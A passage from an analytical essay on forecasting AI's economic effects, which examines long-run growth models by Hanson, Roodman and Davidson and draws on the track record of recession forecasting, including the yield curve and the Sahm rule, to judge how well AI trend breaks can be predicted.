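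A forecaster who saw the sum reach 38 could correctly predict a fall. After five more steps none of the old digits would remain, so the best estimate would be the long-run average of 22.5. But the forecaster could not predict that the sum would then go below average or recover. Public attention may work the same way. When interest in a technology reaches a record, it will probably be lower a few years later, and a forecaster can predict that without a theory of stages.

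Slutsky thought real economies could produce cycles like this, because the effects of a shock such as a harvest failure or a war last for years and overlap with those of the next one. The resulting booms and slumps would be real, but they would have no fixed length, and the number of years since the last slump would be a poor guide to the date of the next.

Statisticians can also create waves by accident when they smooth their data. Kondratiev removed the trend from many of his series and took nine-year moving averages. Ayres shows prices averaged over 25 years and measured against a 50-year average, and says the long wave is clearest in this version. The 25-year average removes quick movements and the comparison with the 50-year average removes slow ones, leaving mostly those in between. Even if the yearly figures were random, this procedure would preserve swings of about 44 to 50 years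 more strongly than any others. A 50-year wave in the smoothed chart is therefore weak evidence of a 50-year wave in the economy.

### Expectations and investment

Defenders of the hype cycle often reply that it should not be read as a law of technical progress. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes Fenn calling it "really an observation" about enthusiasm and the backlash that follows. Linden and Fenn called it an educational tool and recommended other methods for choosing between technologies. They advised managers not to buy a technology only because it is fashionable or ignore it only because it has gone out of fashion.

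That was good advice for AI, because a company that abandoned generative AI in 2025 after its first trials failed would have missed much better models within a year. However, anyone who defends the curve as a guide to expectations can't also use it to predict what the models will be able to do. Even as a guide to expectations, it needs a warning that most technologies in the trough stay there.

Perez's theory also concerns finance and institutions more than technical progress, and she does not set a timetable for the golden age. The theory could still help forecasters anticipate how investors and governments will behave, if it were clear where AI belongs in the sequence. Perez argued in 2024 that AI is part of the information revolution that began in 1971. In that case, the speculative crash has already happened, and AI should now spread widely if governments adopt suitable policies. If AI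 is instead the start of a sixth revolution, the bubble and the crash are still to come.

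## Predicting the next growth era from three earlier ones

Perez's five revolutions all fall within the industrial age, the last of the three ages in Crawford's history. Anyone who expects AI to bring a fourth age has to look further back to estimate how fast the economy would grow in it. Hanson made the most explicit attempt in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He concluded that within a century the world economy might be doubling every couple of weeks, and he published enough detail for readers to check each step.

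### Hanson's three modes

Hanson started with estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of the past, so De Long estimated it from population, reasoning that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the figures for before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates. This gave him 54 data points from 2 million BC to AD 2000.

He then modelled output as a combination of several parts, each of which doubles at a fixed interval. A slow part that starts large dominates at first. A faster part that starts tiny eventually overtakes it, and total growth speeds up. Hanson's preferred rule for combining an old part *x* with a new part *y* was

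total = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When *a* is 1, the total is the sum of the parts. When *a* is large, the total is close to the larger part, so growth changes abruptly. When *a* is close to zero, the change takes a very long time. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the fairly sharp switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the much more gradual switch from farming to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Halvings of the previous doubling time |
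|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 |

Hanson included animal brains, though they are not economic output, because he thought their growth was the relevant process before there were humans. The fossil record suggests that the mass of the largest animals doubled about every 70 million years and that brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years.

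The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is a projection. World output has never doubled that fast, which would require growth of almost 12% a year. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years. In his model, the world was still partway through a slow transition, and industry would not overtake the older part of the economy until 2020.

### From three ratios to a doubling time in weeks

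The three numbers in the last column are similar, and Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble one of the earlier three. Halving the 6.3-year doubling time 7.3, 7.9 or 7.2 times gives a new doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

Three cases can't support a range as narrow as Hanson's. The ratios have a mean of 7.47 halvings and a standard deviation of 0.38, so the 95% prediction interval, 5.0 standard deviations either side of the mean, runs from about 5.6 to 9.3 halvings. Halving 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) that many times gives a next doubling time between 3.5 days and 7 weeks. Any value in even this much wider range would be astonishing, so if all three ratios were sound, the small number of cases would hardly weaken his conclusion.

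The first ratio is hard to defend because it compares the growth of a human economy with the growth of animal brains, which Hanson himself noted are not directly comparable. Without it, only 7.9 and 7.2 remain, with a mean of 7.55. With two cases, the interval extends 11 times the difference between them, or 7.7, on either side of the mean, so it runs from −0.15 to 15.25 halvings. The economy would double every 7 years at the low end, slightly slower than in Hanson's industrial mode, and every 85 minutes at the high end. With so few cases, even rounding the ratios to one decimal place matters. If we calculate them from the doubling times in the table and leave them unrounded, the interval runs from 12 years to 49 minutes.

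The result also depends on how Hanson combined the modes. He tried adding up four exponentials, which used the same number of adjustable parameters and fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In this version, the industrial takeoff consists of two modes, one doubling every 58 years that became dominant in 1730 and one doubling every 15 years that became dominant in 1903. The four ratios are then 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 halvings, which give a next doubling time of 0.1, 0.05, 1 or 4 years. These ratios lack the regularity that made the forecast so precise, and a prediction interval based on them runs from under three hours to more than four centuries.

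An earlier announcement shows how much such choices affected the forecast. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave the next doubling time as between one month and four years. Two years later, the longest doubling time from Hanson's preferred model was 2.3 weeks, about one-ninetieth of the earlier upper limit.

### When the next era would begin

To estimate when the next era would begin, Hanson had to decide how the eras were alike. One possibility was that world output grows by a similar factor in each era. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. It had already doubled more times than that under industry, so on this assumption the next era should have begun in 1996, going by hunting, or 1976, going by farming.

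The other possibility was that each mode stays dominant for a similar number of its own doubling times. In the model, farming was dominant for almost 6,900 years, or about 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. The same number of industrial doublings takes 48 years, which puts the next transition at about 2067, counting from 2020. Using hunting's number of doublings instead gives 2075.

Both versions assume that past eras can help predict the next, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. The first had already failed when Hanson wrote. The second could still prove correct, but the eight-year gap between its two dates, 2067 and 2075, does not measure its accuracy. The prediction interval calculated from those dates runs from 1983 to 2159.

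### Hanson's backtest and his caveats

Hanson ran a *backtest*, which many forecasters omit. He fitted his models to data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with what followed. The four-part sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold growth. In his data, output actually grew 37-fold.

The first forecast was very close, but it came from the version in which the economy of the next era might double as slowly as every four years. Hanson's preferred version, which forecast a doubling time of weeks, was far off, mainly because it dated the full arrival of industry to about 2060 instead of 2020. It estimated industry's doubling time well, at 6.4 years, and Hanson concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates.

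Even the target was partly an assumption. Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that De Long added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Without that adjustment, twentieth-century growth would be nearer 18-fold, assuming the adjustment was spread evenly over the two centuries, but the forecasts would change too.

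The industrial takeoff was also well under way by 1900. The backtest therefore shows that the method could extend a transition that had already started, which is much easier than predicting a new one. To test whether the method could predict a new one, a forecaster would have to stop the data before the Industrial Revolution, when there was only one earlier transition in human output to learn from.

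The years since 2000 provide another test of Hanson's preferred formula. With his published values, it implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, found that output only doubled. If De Long's quality adjustment had continued at the same pace, actual growth would be about 2.3-fold, still well below the prediction. The formula also implies that growth should have been accelerating towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but it has not been.

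Hanson allowed that the economy might be approaching fundamental limits, in which case no faster mode would be possible. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. His main reply to disbelief was that forecasts of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. That is a good reason not to reject a forecast only because it sounds absurd, but many absurd-sounding forecasts have been wrong.

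He also looked for support in archaeology. His later blog post *Testing My Growth Model* noted that his model required a smooth speed-up from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, without the sudden creative revolution that many archaeologists had placed 50,000 years ago. New finds suggested gradual change. Hunters in South Africa had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought, and people in Jordan had lived in a village-like settlement 20,000 years ago. But one would also expect gradual change if there had never been separate growth modes.

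### One continuous acceleration

Several researchers interpret the same history as a single acceleration, in which growth depends on size:

growth rate = s · yᴮ.

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant. If *B* is greater than zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. When *B* is 1, each takes half as long. After a doubling that took 100 years, the next three would take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and infinitely many would fit into the 100 years after that first doubling. The equation therefore predicts infinite size on a definite date.

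In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. When the date arrived, the population scientist Joel Cohen explained in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and that the calculation had a stated margin of error of five and a half years either way.

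That margin extends to 2032, but the forecast failed decades ago. With *B* at 1, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, so the forecast implied growth of about 1.5% in 1960, which was roughly right, and 10% by 2016. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. People who became richer started to have fewer children, and no amount of earlier population data would have revealed this structural break.

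The economist Michael Kremer gave the equation an economic explanation in 1993. More people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and while incomes stay near subsistence, extra output supports more people. Using population estimates going back a million years, he put *B* between 1.0 and 1.2.

Roodman applied the equation to world output and added random shocks. In his model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and so affects all later growth. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated *B* at 0.55, which means each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, a good fit for an equation with so few parameters.

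Starting from 2019, Roodman's model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output would never become infinite. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. These figures depend on the equation being correct. He did not take the infinity literally, since inventions need time to spread and the earth has limited resources. When he added natural resources that economic activity could deplete, the explosion quickly turned into a collapse. He concluded that the long-run economy is unstable, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

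His own checks give reasons to doubt the model. When he refitted it at successive dates using only earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. All four observations since 1990 were unusually low relative to its predictions. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more sudden, and recent growth slower, than a single smooth acceleration implies.

The date of infinity also depends heavily on the data:

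| Calculation | Date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Von Foerster, population | 2026 |
| Hanson's best single accelerating curve, output to 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, De Long's output data to 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman, his own output data to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, output data to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, with prehistoric data and annual figures since 1950 | 2060 |
| Roodman, population | 2175 |

The first three dates have passed. Adding 19 years of output data moved Roodman's median date for the explosion 16 years later, so it remained almost as far in the future. When he applied the model to income per person, income exploded by 6600 BC in the typical simulation.

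A popular version of this argument makes the trend sound more reliable than it is. According to *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite output around the early twenty-first century. Roodman tried something similar, but his calculation often failed to produce an answer for the earliest dates and became stable only around 1500.

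### How good the ancient data are

Both interpretations depend on figures for periods when nobody collected data. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Researchers have copied and adjusted each other's figures so often that agreement between their series is weak evidence of accuracy.

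Hanson's population estimate for about 750,000 BC, half a million people, may be wrong. It comes from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that Weiss had multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed there was an error. If the larger total is right, the population was already above the 4 million usually estimated for 10,000 BC, so it shrank over the 740,000 years in which Hanson has it growing steadily. If Weiss instead misstated the density, Hanson's figure could still be about right.

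Estimates of ancient incomes are no firmer. De Long inferred them from a link between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His method implied that average income rose by more than a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, but the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly.

These errors don't affect every conclusion equally. The older population figures that Hanson discarded imply a doubling time of about 206,000 years for hunters, close to his 224,000, because an average over a million years isn't very sensitive to errors at either end. When Roodman raised or lowered all his early figures together by their full stated uncertainty, the median date moved by only three or four years. But errors that differ from one date to the next could change the shape of the curve, which is what the dispute between separate eras and continuous acceleration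 is about.

Garfinkel thinks the only well-documented acceleration is the one around the Industrial Revolution, and that it could have been a single event instead of part of a longer trend. If so, Hanson's method would have only one ratio left, which is too few to estimate a spread. The researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that much of the data for AD 1 to 1500 was too poor to use. But he pointed out that a model with three separate growth rates has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. When he fitted separate curves to simulated histories that had accelerated continuously, the fits often looked fine. He also thought the better data after 1500 favoured continuous acceleration.

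Cold Takes argues that the dispute matters less than it seems, because both interpretations suggest growth could accelerate dramatically this century. However, the two forecasts don't independently confirm each other, because they extrapolate from largely the same estimates. Cold Takes also concedes there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

### What ignorance leaves open

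Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, and weighed the steady growth of the past 150 years against the acceleration of the past 10,000. Davidson's "ignorance story" is an argument for taking explosive growth seriously that relies on very little ancient data. Davidson argues that someone who doesn't know why growth sped up in the past shouldn't rule out its speeding up again, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to justify ruling it out.

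This is a sound objection to anyone who puts the chance at zero, but it doesn't provide a probability. Suppose there were two accelerations between 10,000 BC and 2019. If an acceleration is equally likely in any year, the chance of another between 2019 and 2100 is about 1.3%. If it is equally likely in any doubling of output, the chance is about 38%. This uses Roodman's figures, on which output doubled about 15.5 times over that period, and assumes growth of 3% a year, which would double it another three and a half times by 2100. A possible reason for counting doublings, given by Hanson, is that a larger economy makes more attempts to discover a new way to grow. We would need evidence about how growth works to know whether that is true. Both estimates also include accelerations that wouldn't be explosive.

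Davidson therefore relied more on a mechanism. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which led to more people and still more ideas. This loop broke in the leading economies around 1880, when people began having fewer children as output rose, and growth soon stopped accelerating. If AI systems could replace human labour, including in research, output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, restarting the loop. Unlike counting eras, this mechanism explains both the earlier acceleration and the recent steady growth, and it identifies what would have to happen before growth could accelerate again. The most serious objection is that a few tasks machines can't do might hold back everything else, as weak links do in Jones's account.

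In a summary for Open Philanthropy, where he worked, Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth driven by AI this century. To get this figure, he combined a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time with a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth would follow. He also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the economy would be doubling only about every 50 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Most economists in the survey Davidson cites would have considered both estimates far too high. On average they expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, although nobody had asked them about advanced AI.

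Davidson's first probability, that human-level AI would arrive in time, now looks low. He chose it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the more recent survey of AI researchers had a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Raising the probability to 80% would give about a 27% chance of explosive growth. His one-in-three chance that such growth would follow human-level AI is much harder to update, because no economy has yet run on such machines.

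## What the record of economic forecasting shows about turning points

The economists in Davidson's survey expected ordinary growth until 2100, so they were in effect forecasting that no new regime would begin. Nobody can score that forecast yet. But economists also forecast growth every year, and every few years a recession comes and many of their forecasts turn out wrong. These annual forecasts provide a long, scored record of how well economists predict *turning points*, the moments when a series changes direction.

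### Five warnings for 153 recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. Most of the analysis uses *consensus* forecasts, which are averages of the forecasts that private-sector economists give to a survey firm.

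In April of the year before, the consensus forecast predicted only 5 of the 153 recessions, a *hit rate* of 3%. It also predicted 8 recessions that never came, so its *precision*, the share of predicted recessions that occurred, was 5 out of 13, or 38%.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
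| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 3% | 38% | 5.9 points |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 9% | 44% | 4.8 points |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | 55% | 76% | 2.0 points |
| October, same year | 118 | 33 | 77% | 78% | 0.4 points |

By the last row, forecasters were mostly describing recessions that had been under way for months. In the first row, they were right about whether output would fall in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases, slightly fewer than the 1,153 they would have gotten right by never forecasting a recession.

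A low hit rate doesn't prove that the forecasters were incompetent, because a growth forecast is a single best guess. Suppose the chance of a recession a year ahead never rises above 40%. A forecaster who always knew the exact chance would still forecast growth every time and miss every recession.

The 153 recessions were also not all separate episodes, since 40 happened in 2009, during one global crisis. Hites Ahir and Prakash Loungani, writing on the economics site VoxEU, report that forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before each one. Once forecasters understood how bad the crisis was, they predicted eight recessions for 2010, but only three of those happened.

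The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes its own forecasts for nearly every country, did no better. In April of the year before, it predicted 6 of the 153 recessions and 14 that did not happen. The correlation between its errors and those of the consensus was above 0.9. According to Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019), Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting checked 469 downturns since 1988 and found that the IMF had predicted four of them by the spring of the year before.

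Forecasters do much better with recoveries than with recessions. Loungani and Trehan (2002) report in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* that in industrial countries, forecasts made the April before a recovery year were wrong by an average of only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points before a recession. Most recessions in those countries ended within a year, so economists could assume the next one would too. That assumption failed in Britain in 1991–92, when the recession lasted longer and forecasters didn't realise it until the middle of the second year.

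### Why economists miss recessions

An and colleagues considered three kinds of explanation. The first is missing information. Data arrive late, models tend to predict a return to normal, and some recessions follow shocks that nobody could foresee. To test part of this, they excluded the recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. The pattern hardly changed, so unforeseen financial crises can't be the main reason.

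Weak incentives may also help explain why forecasters miss recessions. Wrongly predicting a recession may damage an economist's reputation more than missing one along with everybody else. "Most economists are paid to be cheerleaders", the private forecaster Gary Shilling told a magazine. But the IMF, whose incentives differ from those of a bank's economists, made nearly the same errors. Forecasters also missed 175 booms, which An and colleagues defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Reluctance to give bad news can't explain the missed booms, but a preference for staying close to the consensus could explain both failures. Loungani and Trehan cite a study of three countries that found the previous month's consensus strongly influenced individual forecasters.

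The third explanation is that forecasters revise too slowly. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus argued that people take in good or bad news gradually. If so, one revision should help predict the next, which it wouldn't if forecasters used all the news at once. An and colleagues tested this by comparing revisions between October and the following April with revisions over the next six months. Across all years, a one-point revision was followed on average by a further 0.35 points in the same direction, so forecasters did revise too slowly.

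In recession years, however, the follow-on revision was only about 0.09 points, which An and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Forecasters cut their forecasts faster in those years, but their initial forecasts were much too high. Slow revision therefore explains missed recessions less well than it explains ordinary forecast errors.

Averages for recession years can also mislead because those years are selected by their outcome. Even an ideal forecaster would overestimate growth in most recession years and underestimate it in most boom years, since growth in those years turned out unusually low or high. So the large, one-sided errors in the table do not by themselves show bias. The test across all years is better evidence because it shows that forecasters could have predicted some of their own revisions.

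### The inverted yield curve

Since experts miss most recessions, many people prefer a simple rule. The most famous rule uses the *yield curve*, which shows the interest rates on government bonds of different lengths. Long-term bonds normally pay higher rates than short-term ones. When they pay lower rates, the curve is *inverted*, often because investors expect a weak economy and lower interest rates.

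According to the San Francisco Fed's *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve* (2018), the US yield curve inverted 6 to 24 months before each of the nine recessions since 1955, with one false alarm in the mid-1960s. Whether that was a false alarm depends on how recessions are classified. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz counted 1966 as the start of a recession, according to *Does the yield curve predict output*, a survey of this research.

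The bank's economists also asked whether low interest rates had made an inverted yield curve a less reliable signal of recession. Adding the level of rates and several other factors to their models made little difference, so they concluded that the signal was probably as good as ever. In those models, though, an inversion did not make a recession certain. When long and short rates were equal, the estimated chance of a recession twelve months later was only 24%.

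The curve inverted again in 2019, and a recession began in February 2020, though the cause was the pandemic, which bond investors could hardly have foreseen. In July 2022, the yield on two-year bonds rose above that on ten-year bonds and stayed there for about 26 months. By September 2024, BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024) judged that this looked like a false positive. Some analysts turned to a new rule that treats the curve's return to normal as the warning sign. A version on the blog Econbrowser predicted a recession for April 2025, but the same rule would have missed the recessions of 1960–61 and 1990–91.

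Neither recession came. In mid-2026, *Business Cycle Dating*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), still listed February 2020 as the latest peak. An NBER committee dates American recessions and announces them months late, so it could in principle add one. But EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reports that unemployment was 4.1%, its lowest in a year, and that the yield curve had not inverted for two years. The two-year window for a recession had therefore passed, even when counted from the end of the inversion.

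### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), designed her rule to start government payments early in a recession. The rule gives a signal when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average of the previous year. It detects a recession that has just begun rather than predicting one.

Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, tested the rule on the six American recessions between 1970 and 2018. It would have signaled every one, on average within three months of the start, and given no signals outside a recession or its aftermath. TheMoneyIllusion's *Sahm's Rule and mini-recessions* applies a similar rule to a longer period and counts 12 occasions since 1948 when unemployment rose by more than 0.6 points from its low in an expansion. Eleven led into recessions, and the exception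 was in 1959.

Sahm considered the objection that people entering or leaving the workforce might distort the unemployment rate, but replied that the signal was still "remarkably reliable" at the start of recessions. By the end of 2022 she was less sure. In *The Sahm rule*, she called her rule an empirical regularity, not a law of nature, and predicted that if it was ever going to break, it would do so the following year.

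In July 2024, Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* reached 0.53 percentage points, above the 0.50 threshold that signals a recession. Sahm said at the time that "this time really could be different" (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). Unemployment usually climbs because employers lay off workers, who then spend less, which leads other businesses to lay off staff too. In 2024, *Three episodes of the Sahm rule triggered* (Econbrowser, 2024) shows, an unusually large part of the rise came from growth in the number of people looking for work. Sahm pointed to recent immigrants, whose arrival can raise the unemployment rate without starting a spiral of layoffs. By June 2026, the indicator had fallen to 0.07.

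Recessions followed nine of the ten earlier yield-curve inversions, so Laplace's rule of succession gives an 83% chance of a recession after the next one. The Sahm rule was right six times out of six, which gives 88%. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 59% in both cases. If we add 2020 as a success for each and the recent signals as failures, both estimates are still about 80%. The rules were never as reliable as people believed, but they are still useful after one failure.

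The Sahm rule looks less reliable in other countries. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) describes a test of the rule in 32 mostly rich countries, with a separate threshold for each. The rule gave 154 alerts, 37% of them false, and missed 31% of recessions on average. Nearly half of the correct alerts came after the recession had started, and only about one in seven of all alerts gave advance warning of a real recession. Each threshold was also fitted to that country's own history, so the results would probably be worse on new data.

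### The American recession of 2023

In October 2022, a Bloomberg Economics model forecast that an American recession within a year was "effectively certain", according to TIME's *Forecasts for U.S. Recession Within Year Rise in Blow to Biden* (2022). Economists in a December poll put the chance at 70%, CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reported. *Why So Many Economists Were Wrong About Recession* (Cowen, 2023) cites another poll, in which 85% of economists predicted a recession. The economist Jason Furman said on a Ringer podcast that forecasters almost never predict a recession, but this time they did.

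Many forecasters who predicted a recession in 2023 were reasoning from past episodes. Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023) recounts that they expected high interest rates to bring down inflation by causing a recession, as in the 1970s. Former Treasury secretary Larry Summers wrote that every major fall in inflation in the past 70 years had come with a recession. The United States had only eleven recessions in that period, and not all of them brought a major fall in inflation, so this rule also rested on a handful of cases.

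Inflation fell in 2023 and the economy grew. In August 2022, the median forecast for 2023 growth in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters was 1.3%. It fell to 0.7% in November 2022 (Philadelphia Fed, *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters*, 2022), returned to 1.3% in the next survey (Philadelphia Fed, *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters*, 2023), and reached 2.4% by November 2023 (GlobeSt, 2023). The forecast chance of a recession changed more slowly. The consensus estimate stayed at 65% for most of the year, even as growth forecasts rose by two points (Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz, *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed*, 2023).

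This famous forecast would not count as a false alarm by the standard of An and colleagues, who counted a recession forecast only when economists expected output to fall over the full year. Economists in the December poll expected output to shrink in the spring of 2023 but grow by 0.3% over the year. The yield curve, the Sahm rule and the comparison with the 1970s all went wrong in the same unusual expansion after the pandemic, so the three failures of 2022–24 were not independent and amount to one episode in which old economic relationships failed.

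### Why old relations stop working

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a relation that fits past data may fail when policy changes, an argument known as the *Lucas critique*. People act on what they expect, and their expectations depend on the policies they are used to. In the 1960s, for example, American unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expected high inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment.

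A change in expectations may help explain why inflation fell so easily in 2023. Summers told Axios that one reason was a "credibility bonus" from the Federal Reserve's rapid rate increases. If people believe that the central bank will bring inflation down, they ask for smaller increases in wages and prices, and inflation can fall with fewer job losses than in the 1970s. He also credited cheaper oil and better supplies of other goods, so expectations were only part of his explanation.

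Sahm's proposal would have made her rule less reliable. In past recessions, once unemployment had risen by half a point, it had gone on to rise by at least two points. She wanted the government to send out money at the half-point mark to prevent the rest of the rise. If Congress had agreed and the payments had worked, forecasts of a two-point rise based on the old data would have been wrong.

People can also react to a forecast without any change in policy. Campbell Harvey, who first documented the yield curve's record, told WAMC in *Are we saying goodbye to the flawless record of this recession predictor?* (2024) that managers now cut investment early when they see an inversion, which slows growth but makes a serious recession less likely. His explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what managers would have done if they had never heard of the yield curve.

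The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied which kinds of break do the most damage to forecasts. They concluded that the main culprit is a shift in the average level to which a model expects a series to return. Suppose a country's growth has averaged 3% a year, and half of any gap from the average usually disappears by the following year. A forecaster therefore uses

next year's growth = 3 + 0.5 × (this year's growth − 3).

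Growth is at 3% when the long-run average suddenly drops to 1%, but the forecaster keeps the old equation:

| Year after the break | Actual growth | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 3.00% | −1 point |
| 2 | 1.50% | 2.50% | −1 point |
| 3 | 1.25% | 2.25% | −1 point |
| 4 | 1.13% | 2.13% | −1 point |

Each year the forecaster lowers the forecast after seeing the latest figure, but still misses by a full point because the equation keeps predicting a recovery towards 3%. The misses would continue for as long as the equation stayed the same. If the average had stayed at 3% and only the speed of return had changed, the errors would have roughly cancelled out. A run of misses in one direction is therefore a typical sign that the average has shifted. Roodman's model of world output has had such a run since 1990, but with only four observations, a formal test is needed to tell a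 break from bad luck.

James Stock and Mark Watson showed in 2003 that economic indicators often stop predicting well. They examined up to 38 indicators, mostly asset prices such as interest rates and share prices, in seven rich countries over up to 41 years. Some indicators predicted growth or inflation well in some countries and periods, but an indicator's success in one period barely helped predict its success in the next. Someone who picks the best of 38 indicators after a few recessions has the same problem as the researcher who asks 20 questions about three AI booms.

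### How much of this applies to AI

AI forecasters have far less evidence to learn from than economists do. Recessions are frequent, governments measure output every quarter, and economists learn within two years whether a forecast was right. AI has had one or two winters, depending on who counts, and has not yet accelerated economic growth. Economists also had few recessions to study in any one country, so they pooled 63 from different countries. AI research is one worldwide industry with one history, so its forecasters can pool cases only by including other technologies, which may not be comparable.

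In some ways AI should be easier to forecast than the economy. Early estimates of economic output are often wrong, whereas researchers can test a new model on the day it comes out. Companies also announce data centres years before they finish them, so forecasters can see some of the computing power that future models will use. This helps them predict a continued trend or a shortage of chips, but it gives them little warning of a new method or a sudden loss of confidence among investors.

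A consensus forecast of "no change" is weak evidence, and this lesson probably does carry over to AI. When the consensus in April was for growth the next year, a recession came in 148 of 1,293 cases, or 11.4%, barely below the base rate of 11.7%. Economists' expectation of ordinary growth until 2100 should therefore do little to lower anyone's estimate of the chance of an AI-driven acceleration. It should not raise the estimate either, because breaks are no more common just because experts usually miss them.

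When the consensus predicted a recession, it was right 38% of the time, about three times the base rate. This suggests that experts deserve more weight when they forecast a break in trend than when they don't. But there were only 13 such forecasts, and the 95% interval for the share that were right runs from 18% to 65%. The confident recession forecasts of 2022 also show that an expert consensus can rest on one analogy.

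The American record also counts against the idea that a third AI winter is "due". Loungani and Trehan cite research showing that, since the Second World War, expansions have not become more likely to end as they got older. AI booms might become more likely to end with age, perhaps because debts build up, but then a forecaster should measure the debts rather than the boom's age. The rules about AI winters have less evidence behind them than the Sahm rule, which had worked in six recessions out of six and still failed. Sahm could anticipate that failure because she understood why unemployment normally keeps rising and could see what was different this time.

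When forecasters revise slowly, a forecast that has started to move will probably move further in the same direction, whether towards faster progress or slower. Slow revision doesn't help to predict when forecasts will start to move. Some people argue that it is a reason to expect a break, since experts always lag behind events, but the evidence doesn't support this. If AI forecasters behave like economists in ordinary years, a recent shift in their views is worth extending a little. However, the figure of 0.35 comes from growth forecasts, and there is no reason to expect the same number for AI.

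Even for growth, extending the latest revision can mislead. Between August and November 2022, the Philadelphia survey's growth forecast for 2023 fell by 0.6 points. Multiplying that revision by 0.35 would have predicted a further fall of about 0.2 points, to 0.5%. Three months later, the forecast had risen to 1.3%.

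## Deciding whether an AI trend has entered a new regime

Economists usually need several years of wrong forecasts before they accept that an old average no longer holds. AI forecasters sometimes announce a new regime after only a few months in which measured progress speeds up or levels off. If the change is real, it is more useful than any comparison with railways or AI winters, because a forecaster can extend the new trend. But a few models released close together can make almost any trend appear to have changed.

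### Three eras of training compute

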